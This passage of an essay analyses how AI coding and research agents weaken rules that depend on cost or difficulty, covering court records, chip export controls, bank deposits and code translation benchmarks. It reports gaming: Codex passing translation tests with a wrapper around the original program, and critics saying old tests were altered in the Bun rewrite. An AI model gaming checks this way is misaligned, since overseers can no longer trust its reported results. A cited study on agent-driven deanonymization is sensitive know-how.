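# How AI coding and research agents weaken rules that depend on difficulty

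## Rules that work because something is hard

Friction is the money, time, effort or skill that an action takes, regardless of whether the action is legal. Many rules depend on it. For example, a government can leave a record open to everyone and still expect few people to read it, because reading it means a trip to a courthouse and an afternoon with a clerk. AI agents, which are language models that operate software tools over many steps with little human help, now do much of the work that made such tasks slow. When that work becomes easy, a rule may no longer have the effect its makers expected, even though its wording hasn't changed.

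### Practical obscurity

In 1978, CBS reporter Robert Schakne and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to ask the FBI for the criminal histories of four brothers named Medico, whose company a Pennsylvania commission had linked to organized crime. FOIA entitles anyone to a federal agency's records unless an exemption applies. The FBI kept such histories, known as rap sheets, on more than 24 million people. It released the files of three brothers after they died but refused to release the fourth brother's.

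Most of the information in a rap sheet is already public, because arrests, convictions and sentences are public events and some courthouse usually has the records. The journalists therefore argued that the surviving brother had almost no privacy left to protect, and a federal appeals court agreed. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). It saw "a vast difference" between what a person might find by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and a computerized summary in one place. It used the government's term, "practical obscurity", for the protection that the scattered records had provided. The justices noted that the government had spent money collecting and indexing the records, which would have made no sense if the information had been freely available. They also noted that a computer keeps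 information that people would otherwise have forgotten long before the subject turned 80, when the FBI discarded rap sheets.

The court held that agencies may withhold rap sheets on private citizens without weighing each request. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989) then told agencies to apply the same standard whenever personal information was already public elsewhere.

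The ruling settled what the FBI had to hand over, but it was distance, opening hours and paper records that kept people from driving from county to county and assembling the same list by hand. The protection could therefore weaken while the ruling stood. In 2011 the First Amendment Coalition, summarizing a commentary in Politico, reported that people could now get such information from the federal courts' national online database, and that a federal judge had acknowledged this. That database covers only federal cases, so it replaced only part of the old search.

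### Latent constraints

*Structural Rights in Privacy* (Harry Surden, 2007) builds a general argument from this kind of case. It starts from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's idea that law is one of several things that restrain conduct, along with prices, social norms and physical or technical barriers. All of them work by making an action more burdensome. Surden calls the physical and technical barriers structural constraints and divides them into two kinds. An explicit constraint is one that somebody built to limit conduct, such as a fence or an encryption scheme. A latent constraint is a by-product of the technology of the day that limits what people do, although nobody designed it or wrote it into a rule.

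Surden gives paper court files as one example. A single case can produce thousands of documents, some containing social security numbers or bank details. Anyone could read them, but that meant visiting the records office, asking a clerk for boxes and going through them page by page, so hardly anyone searched the files for strangers' details. Another of Surden's examples is secretly sequencing someone's DNA to learn which diseases they might get, which was too expensive in 2007.

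Expense can protect a person who has no legal right to protection. Surden uses the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's definition, under which a person holds a right of this kind when other people have a duty to leave one of that person's interests alone. If expense keeps other people away just as reliably, the person is in much the same position as a rights-holder, but has no grounds to sue when the expense disappears. Some statutes leave this gap. IAPP's *The paradox of publicly available data* notes that Oregon's privacy act does not count information lawfully available from government records as personal data, and that California's Delete Act has a similar exclusion. The European Union's data protection regulation has none.

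A latent constraint can stop people whom a law fails to deter. A law deters through its expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught and punished multiplied by the size of the punishment, and a person who stands to gain more than that may go ahead anyway. A high enough cost stops that person too, without any police. Suppose a private file is worth $500 to a snoop, the fine for compiling it is $10,000, and the chance of having to pay is 1 in 100. The expected fine is only $100, which doesn't deter the snoop, but having to spend $2,000 to gather the papers does. If gathering them costs only $4, the total expected cost falls to $104 and the snoop goes ahead. The fine had looked adequate only because the papers were so expensive to gather.

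A latent constraint protects an interest only while the act it prevents remains difficult. A technology that makes the act easier removes the protection without a legislative vote or court ruling. Surden compares the result to the repeal of a statute that nobody decided to repeal. He describes the erosion as gradual and the loss as sudden. Both can be true because an act can get easier for years with little visible effect until it becomes worth the effort to many people at once. Lawmakers tend to notice late because they have no reason to ask what is preventing a problem that has never arisen. For the same reason, the absence of a law is poor evidence that anyone chose to leave an interest unprotected.

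The labor of copying a book once helped copyright law limit copying. Photocopiers, personal computers and the internet removed that labor, leaving only the legal ban. Surden interprets digital rights management, the software locks that publishers put on music and films, as a deliberate attempt to rebuild the lost barrier.

The claim that society "relied" on a difficulty is open to dispute, because the difficulty may have existed without anyone depending on it. Surden concedes that it is often unclear which was the case, and that whether an interest deserves protection is a policy question outside his framework.

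### Levels of friction

Surden's barriers tend to be all or nothing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Levels of Friction*, gives a finer scale. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, sorts activities by how much stands in the way of doing them:

0. Automatic: the default, or something the state requires or heavily subsidizes.
1. Legal and everywhere, with almost nothing in the way.
2. Available and mostly safe, but annoying to get.
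3. Illegal or tricky, with some risk of legal trouble or disgrace.
4. Illegal, and the authorities will actively try to stop it, as with murder.
5. So dangerous that governments will go to extremes to prevent it, as with terrorism.
6. Physically impossible, like perpetual motion.

The scale deliberately combines whether something is legal with how much trouble it is to do. Building a house is legal, but enough obstruction can put it at level 3 or 4 in practice.

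Mowshowitz's central claim is that moving an activity from level 2 to level 1, or from either of those to level 0, can break a system built around the old level, because the friction was "load bearing". A shop can offer generous refunds as long as asking for one is a bother. Job applications used to be tedious, which kept their number low enough that an employer could post a vacancy and read what came in. Mowshowitz reports that AI-assisted applications for software jobs now flood the public portals, and applicants get nowhere unless they find a channel that still takes effort. American sports betting moved from level 2 to level 1 when it reached phone apps, and participation rose sharply. People could already do all of these things, but doing them was a nuisance. Mowshowitz relies on examples, not measurements, and he adds that a broken system is not always a loss.

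Mowshowitz's most ambitious example is lawsuits. Suing someone is slow and expensive, and courts have limited capacity partly because most people with a grievance never file. Mowshowitz thinks courts may be overwhelmed if AI drafts the filings. AI Frontiers' *Hyperlaw* cites one study in which AI help made legal tasks 12 to 32 percent faster and another in which it raised law students' productivity by as much as 130 percent. But it also notes that cheaper drafting produces more complete contracts, which leave less to fight over. An essay in AI as Normal Technology is more doubtful, arguing that legal outcomes could stay expensive because of rules against practicing law without a license, opponents who have the same tools, and the need for human involvement. Arbel (2025) proposes that courts use AI themselves to handle more cases, and expects efforts to stop litigants from using it to fail.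 The disagreement is about what happens when one step in a process gets easier and the others don't, and the same question comes up wherever an agent does only part of a job.

### Four kinds of friction

For software, chips and research it helps to keep four sorts of friction apart.

Switching cost is the money, effort and disruption involved in leaving a product or supplier. It includes retraining staff, moving data, renegotiating contracts and outages during the change. A bank may keep a forty-year-old accounts program solely because of this cost.

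Engineering effort is the work of writing, rewriting and testing software that competent people already know how to build. It mostly takes working hours, which a large enough budget can cover.

Porting software, or making code written for one chip or system work on another, can be difficult. The code may fail to start, run slowly, or give wrong answers. This difficulty makes US export controls on AI chips more effective, because a buyer cut off from Nvidia's chips also has to port the software written for them.

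Scarce expertise means that few people can do the work and hiring does not quickly increase their number. Some of this expertise is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and written instructions do not fully convey. Deadlines for installing security patches take this scarcity into account, because specialists have needed time to turn a published fix into a working attack.

Real projects combine these kinds of difficulty. A company that moves a program to a new chip spends engineering hours, may need a rare specialist, and then pays to retrain the program's users. Different changes reduce each kind of difficulty. Cheaper labor directly lowers the barrier of engineering effort, but it does little about scarce expertise unless the labor comes with the skill, and it doesn't change the contracts or the need for retraining.

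### What an AI agent does

ITIF's *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* (2026) describes an agent as a system that plans a task, retrieves information and acts across multiple steps. A chatbot, by contrast, answers a prompt and stops. In practice, a person gives the agent a goal, and the model writes a command, such as a web search or an instruction to run a program. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the output. The model reads the output and writes the next command, and this repeats until the task is finished or the agent gives up. A coding agent, for example, edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again. *Law-Following AI* (2025) defines agents more narrowly, as systems that handle computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. The looser definition is more useful here because it leaves competence to be measured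 task by task.

AI agents make difficult work easier in several ways. Tasks that took hours of paid labor can take minutes of computing. Failed attempts take little time and money, so trial and error can replace some of the judgment that would have avoided them. One person can run many copies of an agent at once. The model also supplies knowledge from its training, so its user no longer needs to know the programming language or the field beforehand. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents might also cut the cost of coordinating work inside companies enough for one firm to have a much wider range of capabilities.

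Practical obscurity was the main protection for many people who write online under pseudonyms, because unmasking one took an investigator hours. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities, removed the direct identifiers, and gave an agent with web access a description of each user. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67 percent) and declined to guess for most of the rest. When it did offer a name, it was right 90 percent of the time. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

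Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that those profiles were easier than most, because people who link their real name are not trying very hard to hide. In two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent found 25 to 52 percent. It also identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interview transcripts, although the researchers had to judge the matches by hand. The 67 percent is therefore not an estimate of how often the agent would identify a careful person with a pseudonym. The finding about price is more reliable. The agent used the same clues that a skilled investigator would have noticed, and only the cost of following them up changed. On Mowshowitz's scale, that is a move from level 2 toward level 1, without any change in the law.

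### What else friction blocks

Not every such move does damage. Switching costs keep customers with suppliers who serve them badly, and they keep new competitors out. The owner of a broken machine may be unable to repair it because only the manufacturer's engineers understand its software. Scientists rarely check one another's published results when a check takes weeks, so errors survive. Surden compares latent constraints to speed limits, which also prohibit some safe driving. Difficulty likewise stops harmless and useful conduct along with harmful conduct. He recommends that a replacement rule cover only conduct known to be undesirable and leave the rest unrestricted.

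*Out of sight, out of bounds* (2009), by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which lost the 1989 case, describes how the ruling's reasoning spread to state courts and to disputes over putting court records online. In one federal case, the court refused a man's request for documents he had obtained under FOIA years earlier, on the ground that they had since become obscure. The difficulty of searching records shielded officials as well as private citizens. Open-government advocates object that arrest records do show what the government is doing, for instance when arrests never lead to a prosecution.

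Writers disagree about whether less friction should be the default. Mowshowitz thinks it should, and asks for reasons to keep friction. Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, argue that the drive to remove friction from digital life has hidden social harms, and they want regulators to restore some of it, for example by requiring a delay before a post goes public. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) defends the friction that slows down authorities, warning that perfect enforcement by AI agents could obstruct efforts to reform the law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the habit of answering each fast-moving technology with fast new legislation. That objection has some force here, because if the lost friction mainly held back competition, repair or the checking of results, it may not need replacing.

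## Finding and measuring the difficulty a rule depends on

Whether a lost friction needs replacing depends on what it was doing, and the wording of a rule seldom records that. An assessor can work it out by asking four questions in order:

1. What outcome should the rule prevent?
2. Who would have to do what to bring that outcome about anyway?
3. Which of those steps does the law forbid, and which are only expensive?
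4. If the expensive steps cost a tenth as much, what would still stop people?

### Working through the questions

US export controls on AI chips show why the assessor should start from an outcome rather than the rule's text. Since October 2022, the controls have restricted sales of advanced chips to China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) quotes the policy researcher Haydn Belfield, who saw in them "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". If the goal is to limit the advanced AI that China can build, a Chinese laboratory can defeat it without breaking American law by getting equal results from chips made in China.

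That route takes chips, people to rewrite the software, and time to test it. How much each obstacle matters depends on who faces it. Ansari separates commercial actors, well-funded groups outside government, and states. A $40,000 engineering bill might stop a student or a small company, but it never stopped a state, so a state gains little when the bill falls.

The law forbids the sale of the chips but not rewriting Nvidia software for another chip, which is only slow and costly. A third category, which is easy to confuse with friction, consists of enforcement abilities that the controls assume but don't provide. According to Ansari, these are checking who uses a chip after its sale, detecting chips that reach China through other countries, and stopping buyers from renting equivalent computing or combining many weaker chips. These gaps existed before AI agents did, and an assessor should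 list them separately, or people will blame agents for the failure of a control that nobody could verify.

Zvi Mowshowitz advises watching relative as well as absolute friction, because people tend to choose the easiest option. A buyer who can smuggle chips, rent them abroad or rewrite software for domestic ones will probably pick whichever is easiest. A control can therefore become less effective when an alternative gets easier, even if the act it forbids is as hard as before.

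The stress test assumes that the cost of an act falls to a tenth of its current level. The exact fraction is arbitrary, but the drop is large enough to bring in people who could not previously afford the act, and the assessor does not have to settle the current price of an agent. If almost nothing would still hold people back at the lower cost, the rule depends on difficulty. If scarce hardware or a credible threat of prosecution would still hold them back, the rule keeps some of its force.

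### Six levers and what they lean on

A lever is a way for a government, company or institution to influence how AI is built or used. The table applies the four questions to six levers. The last column is a judgment, and the answer can differ between actors.

| Lever | Outcome to prevent | What it forbids | Hidden friction | What remains at a tenth of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | A rival state building advanced AI at scale | Selling listed chips to restricted buyers | Rewriting and tuning software for other chips | The limited supply and speed of those other chips |
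| Disclosure and patch periods | Attacks on machines that still lack a fix | Early publication, or late installation, under a policy or agreement | The time and skill needed to turn a published fix into an exploit | Criminal law, network defenses, and however fast users install the fix |
| Withheld research details | Outsiders repeating a dangerous or valuable result | Often nothing, beyond employees' duty of secrecy | Working out the missing steps by trial and error | Data, laboratory equipment, materials and computing |
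| Restrictions on researchers | Rare skills reaching a rival | Certain jobs, visits or collaborations | The small number of people who can do the work | Tacit knowledge that the agent lacks |
| Software licenses | Use of a program on terms its owner rejects | Copying the code outside the license | Writing an equivalent program from scratch | Copyright in the original code, patents, and access to the owner's data |
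| Dependence on one supplier | Customers escaping the supplier's terms | Leaving before a contract ends, and often nothing else | Moving data, rewriting connected programs, retraining staff | Contract penalties, retraining, and the risk of an outage |

Two of these levers forbid very little. A laboratory that leaves the training recipe out of a paper binds its own staff to secrecy, but an outsider who rediscovers the recipe breaks no promise. A supplier whose customers stay because leaving is too much trouble may have no legal hold on them after the contract expires. Both levers depend mostly on how hard it is to rediscover the recipe or switch suppliers, so they could weaken considerably if agents make those tasks easier.

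Software licenses are different because they rely on a real prohibition as well as on difficulty. Copyright covers a program's code but generally leaves others free to write their own program that does the same job. For large programs, hardly anyone used to be able to afford that. When rewriting becomes cheaper, a license's owner can lose the bargaining power that came from the expense, even though the license is still enforceable.

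A patch period works only if users install the fix before attackers can build an exploit. If attackers need three weeks and users install the fix within two weeks, the period works. If attackers need only two days, the same period leaves users exposed for up to twelve days, even though the policy and the users' speed haven't changed.

### A simple cost model

In a simple model, an actor goes ahead when the expected gain exceeds the cost of labor, computing, waiting and checking:

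*pV* > *L* + *C* + *W* + *H*

Here *V* is the value of success to the actor and *p* is the probability of success. *L* is paid labor, *C* is computing, *W* is the loss from waiting, and *H* is the human time spent checking the result. If the act is illegal, the right side also includes the expected penalty.

Every number in this example is invented. A company wants a program that would take a skilled engineer 400 hours to write at $100 an hour, or $40,000. The program is worth only $20,000 to the company, so the company doesn't proceed. Then an agent becomes able to write it for $2,000 of computing, and an engineer checks the work in 20 hours for another $2,000. The total is now $4,000, so the company proceeds. Checking used to be a small part of the cost and is now half of it.

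The company would still go ahead if the agent's work took much longer to check or failed more often. Checking could take 180 hours instead of 20 before the total reached $20,000. If the agent succeeded only one time in four, and the engineer needed the full 20 hours to discover each failure, a success would cost $16,000 on average. At one success in five, the company would break even. If failures were obvious, for example because the program didn't start, the engineer would check only the attempt that worked. At one success in four, the average cost would then be $10,000, with $8,000 for computing and $2,000 for checking. Work that comes with a cheap, automatic test of success is therefore much more exposed than work without one.

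Delay can cost more than wages. Suppose the program loses $1,000 in value every week because competitors are catching up. An engineer working full time needs ten weeks, which adds $10,000 to the cost, while an agent that finishes in two days avoids almost all of it. An exploit similarly loses value as users patch the flaw it targets.

When a task gets cheaper, the effect on a rule depends on how many actors value the task at between the new cost and the old one. The percentage fall in cost is therefore a poor guide to how much more often the task will be done. If 10 companies value the program at more than $40,000 and another 300 value it at between $4,000 and $40,000, a fall in cost from $40,000 to $4,000 raises the number who proceed from 10 to 310. Without those 300 companies, the number would stay at 10.

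Making the agent cheaper soon brings smaller savings. If its computing bill fell by another 90%, to $200, the total would drop only from $4,000 to $2,200. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic theory around this point. They expect the cost of automating a task to fall steeply as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying the result can fall. They note that the first widely adopted AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds.

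The paper by Catalini and colleagues is a theoretical model that assumes the cost of checking falls slowly. That assumption is too strong for some properties of software, which a test suite can check in minutes without anyone reading the program. Using a second AI model as the checker is less reassuring because, as Catalini and colleagues warn, models share blind spots, so the second may approve the first one's mistakes.

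The need for checking also restrains some actors far more than others. A bank that runs a faulty payments program pays for the fault, but someone who sends a million fraudulent messages hardly cares if a tenth of them are garbled. Catalini and colleagues argue that skipping verification becomes rational for an actor when other people bear most of the harm. In the invented example, skipping it reduces the actor's expense from $4,000 to $2,000. A rule that depends on the expense of checking may therefore stop careful people but not careless ones.

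### What to measure

A success rate, the share of attempts that work, means little without the number of tries allowed. An agent that succeeds on 20 percent of independent tries will succeed at least once in ten tries 89 percent of the time. The 89 percent figure applies to an actor who can easily recognize a success, while someone who can't tell good results from bad ones still has only a 20 percent chance of using a good one. Models also tend to repeat their own mistakes, so the actual chance of at least one success in ten tries is usually below 89 percent.

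Cost per success is the total spent on all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. Counting only the successful attempts can greatly understate it. For example, if a developer makes 500 attempts at $100 of computing each and publishes the five that succeeded, each success cost $10,000, but someone who sees only the published results would estimate $100.

Leaving out human checking is just as misleading. Lermen and colleagues' price of $1.50 to $6 for unmasking a pseudonymous user doesn't include checking the result. One in ten of the agent's names was wrong, so anyone who needed to be certain would have to check every name. If each check took half an hour at $100 an hour, checking would add about $56 to the cost of every correct identification. The total would still be far below what an investigator usually charges for hours of work, but it would be at least roughly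 ten times the quoted price.

Elapsed time runs from the start of the job to a usable result. It includes waiting for approvals, equipment and people, and an agent doesn't necessarily shorten those waits. Running a hundred copies of the agent at once reduces elapsed time only where the work divides into independent pieces.

The skill a task requires is best described by identifying the least qualified person who can complete it with the agent's help. An expert who picks the task, prepares the files and recognizes a dead end contributes skill that isn't included in the computing bill. To measure the skill required, researchers need to give the same task to people with different levels of training, with and without the agent.

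A rule's exposure also depends on the number of capable actors, meaning those with the skill, the money and access to a good enough model. This number is the hardest quantity to estimate and probably the most important. If the number of organizations worldwide that can do a task rises from 50 to 50,000, the problem is different than if it rises from 50 to 60, even if the cost per success is the same.

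A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, measures only some of this. Its tasks need answers that someone can score, and Catalini and colleagues expect agents to take over measurable tasks first. A benchmark score can therefore overstate what agents do when the goal is vague, the files are incomplete or a defender is fighting back. For example, the agent that Lermen and colleagues tested did worse on Reddit users than on forum users who had once linked their own names. A score can also understate what agents do, because people outside a test can allow more attempts, add tools, or step in when the agent gets stuck.

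If an agent completed a task two years ago, it is reasonable to assume that a current one can, but a failure from two years ago is little evidence that the task is still difficult. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a review of British AI regulation, cited 2024 research in reporting that agents could automate certain scam calls and some components of cyberattacks. An assessor in late 2026 can treat those abilities as a minimum, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the remaining components are still difficult.

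### Institutions that need customers to stay

An institution can come to depend on switching costs without issuing any rule. Ritchie and colleagues expect agents to make it faster and easier for consumers to move to better products. That should benefit consumers, but it could also destabilize institutions that rely on customers staying, so the researchers ask regulators to watch for such effects.

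Bank deposits are a good test case. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that US checking accounts paid 0.1 percent on average, when savers could get between 3.3 and 5 percent elsewhere. Moving $2,000 to an account that pays 3.3 percent would earn an extra $64 a year. Many people wouldn't give up an afternoon for that, but an agent that finds the account, completes the forms and transfers the money saves them most of that time.

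Banks earn a great deal from this inertia. Drechsler, Savov and colleagues (2025), in *Deposit Franchise Runs*, calculate how much it was worth when interest rates rose in the year before March 2023. Short-term rates rose by nearly 5 percentage points and long-term rates by 2.5. US banks held $17 trillion of long-term loans and securities, which lost about 4 percent of their value for each point that long-term rates rose. The implied loss was 10 percent, or $1.7 trillion, against bank equity of $2.2 trillion. But banks historically pass on only about 40 percent of a rate rise to depositors. Keeping the other 60 percent gave them an extra 3 percent a year on $17 trillion of deposits, or $510 billion, enough to make up the loss in just over three years.

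If agents had shopped around for savers and forced banks to pass on 80 percent, banks would have kept 1 percent, or $170 billion a year, instead of 3 percent. They would have needed ten years to recover.

The profits also vanish if the depositors leave. The bank then loses the income that was going to cover the fall in the value of its loans, which can make it insolvent. Depositors whose balances exceed the insurance limit know this, so each has a reason to leave if the others do. Drechsler and colleagues show that such a run can happen even if the bank can sell all its assets at full market value. Regulators have tried to prevent runs by making banks hold assets that sell quickly, but that doesn't stop this kind of run. The requirement doesn't forbid depositors from leaving, and it may have seemed to work partly because they rarely bothered to.

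Economists disagree about how many banks are exposed. Drechsler and colleagues put the share at under 1 percent in 2023, essentially the banks that did fail, while Jiang and colleagues had estimated one third without government intervention. The low figure depends heavily on insured depositors staying. Haddad, Hartman-Glaser and Muir (2023) argue that insured deposits can run too, and describe conditions in which a depositor does best to leave at once despite the switching cost. None of this work measures the effect of AI agents, but agents make runs on insured deposits more plausible, because insurance removes the fear of losing money but not the attraction of a higher rate.

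In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal AI assistant, and the following month large banks began to block such agents. Citigroup doesn't let outside agents log in to customer accounts, and Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase will block outside agents until its own protective tools are ready. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) counts four big banks that block agents using a customer's login.

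The banks cite fraud and uncertainty over who pays when an agent makes a mistake, but they also have a financial interest. Albu reports that Apollo's chief economist calculated that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and that paying 3 percent on them would cost $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined earnings. That is an upper limit at that rate, because it assumes the banks would have to pay interest on every dollar. Most of the money would go to their customers, which makes the restrictions harder to defend as consumer protection alone.

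Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned in November that AI agents might notice a better rate or a sign of trouble and move deposits automatically, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). The experts consulted by Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, doubted that this would happen soon, citing technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. The technical hurdles are a good reason for doubt as long as banks keep agents out. Inertia is a weaker reason because agents reduce it, although a saver must still choose an agent and trust it with an account.

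Agents may also create switching costs of their own. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that a person who has spent years with one AI system would lose its memory of their preferences and history by moving to another. It predicts that this will concentrate the market in a few firms, and that the effect will be weaker where people have a right to take their data with them and competing systems can read it. A saver whose assistant can change their bank in minutes could still find it hard to change assistants.

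## Translating and rewriting software

Replacing a software system is usually much harder than switching banks. A program that has run for decades has undocumented behavior that other programs depend on. For example, a company's tax reports might add up only because its payroll system rounds half-cents upward. Anyone who moves the program to another language has to find and reproduce such quirks. They also have to replace the libraries (ready-made code) that the old program uses, test the result, and switch over a system that people are using. A mistake during the switch can delay wages or payments, so many companies keep the old system.

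These costs have also kept much insecure software in use. A small mistake in a program written in C, a language from the 1970s, can let the program read or overwrite the wrong part of memory, and attackers exploit such mistakes to take over machines. Rust, a newer language, rejects most of them before the program runs. Yet Wallach (2026), in a keynote on work at the US defense research agency DARPA, still called a full rewrite of old C software too expensive.

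DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* describes the TRACTOR program, which funds teams to automate the translation and aims for code as good as a skilled Rust developer's. MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the work. According to *CRISP & CLEAR*, a page by the participating firm Galois, older rule-based translators produce wordy Rust that keeps C's dangers, while AI models working alone run into compiler errors and make things up. TRACTOR therefore combines language models with tools that analyze the original program.

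### How an agent translates a program

The agent reads the source files and works out which parts depend on which. It rewrites each part in the new language and runs the compiler, which turns source code into instructions for a chip and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. The agent uses the error messages to correct the code. Once the code compiles, the agent runs tests, compares the output with the original program's, and fixes any differences.

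*ReCodeAgent* (Ibrahimzada and Kroening, 2026) divides translation among several agents. The user supplies only the project and the target language. Translating a project cost $15.30 on average, and the system improved the test pass rate by 60.8 percent over earlier methods. *CodeMeepo* (2026), a paper on a rival system, objects that ReCodeAgent checks its work mainly against tests that it translated or wrote itself. That can hide errors, because an agent that misunderstands the original code may build the same misunderstanding into the test.

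### Results on benchmarks

*RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by hiding the tests. It gave four coding agents 21 open-source projects to translate, for instance from C++ to Rust. The agents could read all the source code but none of the 11,616 tests. On projects under 10,000 lines, the translations passed 91.3 percent of tests on average. The average fell to 66.9 percent for projects of 10,000 to 50,000 lines and to 15.3 percent for larger ones. Nearly all the translations compiled, so compiling is poor evidence that a translation works.

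Many of the large translations failed because the agents stopped too soon. They had four hours for each project, but even the slowest agent averaged only 39 minutes. One agent translated a 122,000-line website generator into just 1,059 lines. Other failures had small causes. In one translation, a single counting error made 96 percent of the tests fail. In another, the two languages' text-search tools followed slightly different rules, so some search patterns silently stopped working.

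Li and colleagues work at Modelcode AI, a vendor in this field, and they tested models from late 2025. Current agents can reasonably be expected to do at least as well on small projects, but the earlier models' failures on large projects no longer show the limit of what agents can do.

Someone without the source code has to rebuild a program from its behavior. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 working programs with their documentation and asked for new versions that behaved identically. None of the nine models fully reproduced any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 percent of the tests on only 3 percent of the programs.

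The same model did far better on a similar benchmark, Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that it solved 56 percent of the tasks. One of these was rebuilding gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251, and the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

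Some of the gap comes from the benchmarks' different programs, and some probably comes from feedback. Yang and colleagues' agents saw no tests, and Opus 4.7 stopped after an average of 93 steps and $3.81, although it was allowed 1,000 steps. In MirrorCode, Epoch AI lets agents check their work against about two-thirds of the tests and hides the rest. An agent that can see failing tests has evidence that its work is unfinished. One MirrorCode run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

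The benchmark's developers, quoted in Import AI (2026), say the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent. Every model they tested still failed the most complex tasks. The agents may also have seen the original open-source programs during training. Epoch AI found that the models succeeded on some programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on some they had memorized, so memorization doesn't explain most of the results. Memorization may still have helped, and it would help much less with a company's private code.

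Li and colleagues tested eight languages, but not COBOL, a business language from 1959 that many banks and government agencies still use. A bank's COBOL system is often private, tied to one kind of mainframe computer, and dependent on a particular database and overnight schedule. Results on open-source tools therefore probably overstate what an agent could do with such a system unaided.

### Two large projects

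In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a much larger test, in which he had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler. In two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler can build a working version of the Linux operating system for three families of chips, and it passes 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites.

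The compiler cannot fully replace GCC, the standard open-source compiler. Its programs run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimizations turned off, and it uses GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. In a review that Willison (2026) quotes, compiler expert Chris Lattner compared it to a competent textbook implementation.

Most of Carlini's own effort went into tests and feedback. At one point all 16 agents were stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux and kept overwriting one another's fixes. To split the problem into smaller ones that the agents could check, Carlini had GCC, a trusted older compiler, compile most of the Linux files and Claude's compiler handle only the rest. If the resulting system failed, the fault lay in the files that Claude's compiler had handled, so each agent could search a different batch.

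A second project replaced software that people were already using. Bun runs JavaScript programs, and its developer, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust because memory errors kept recurring. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* reports that about 64 copies of Claude did the work in 11 days for about $165,000. Sumner thinks a human team would have needed about a year. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the original at 535,496 lines, more than twice the size of the largest project that Li and colleagues tried. The rewrite therefore cost about 31 cents a line, not counting Sumner's time.

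Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the new version since June 17, and Willison reports that hardly anyone noticed the change. Sumner works at Anthropic, which has an interest in the project looking good, but months of daily use are still better evidence than a benchmark score. Heise's *AI Porting* cites critics who complained that the project had changed some old tests so that the new version would pass. They also objected to how often Claude had used Rust's "unsafe" keyword, which lets code skip some of the language's memory checks.

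### What passing tests leaves open

A test suite checks only the cases that somebody thought of. Yang and colleagues found that the developers' tests for PHP, a language behind many websites, ran about 65 percent of its lines of code. A rewrite could behave differently in the rest without failing a test. Even the lines that the tests run may go wrong on other inputs.

Security needs a separate check. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* notes that Rust guarantees memory safety only if neither the program nor anything it depends on uses "unsafe" code. The guarantee also doesn't cover other flaws, such as a login page that accepts the wrong password. Ordinary tests mostly show that a program does what its users want, but attackers look for inputs no normal user would enter.

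Code that works can still be hard to change. Yang and colleagues found that models tend to put everything in one large file with long functions. In Carlini's project, new features and repairs frequently broke things that had worked. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* describes a benchmark in which agents keep extending their own earlier code. The four leading entries, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, solved 14 to 16 percent of the stages on the strictest score and 66 to 74 percent on the most lenient. A company that saves money on a translation may therefore spend some of the savings later on maintenance.

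An agent can also pass tests without rewriting the program. In an early trial by Li and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex scored 99.5 percent, but on half the projects it had written a wrapper that ran the original program. The researchers then explicitly banned such shortcuts. A wrapper is useless to anyone trying to replace the original program, because it still contains that program, along with its license and security flaws.

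An existing test suite records some of the undocumented behavior that makes rewriting expensive, and it lets the agent measure its progress. If there is no test suite, the team can run the old program on many inputs and save the outputs as new tests. Yang and colleagues had an agent write tests in this way, and its tests for PHP ran 62 percent of the code, close to the 65 percent run by the developers' own tests. But that agent could also read the source code and the existing tests, so a customer who has only the running program would probably miss more. If there are no tests and the old system no longer runs, people have to decide from documents and memory what the new one should do, and an agent can't settle that by trial and error.

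### Licenses that require shared source code

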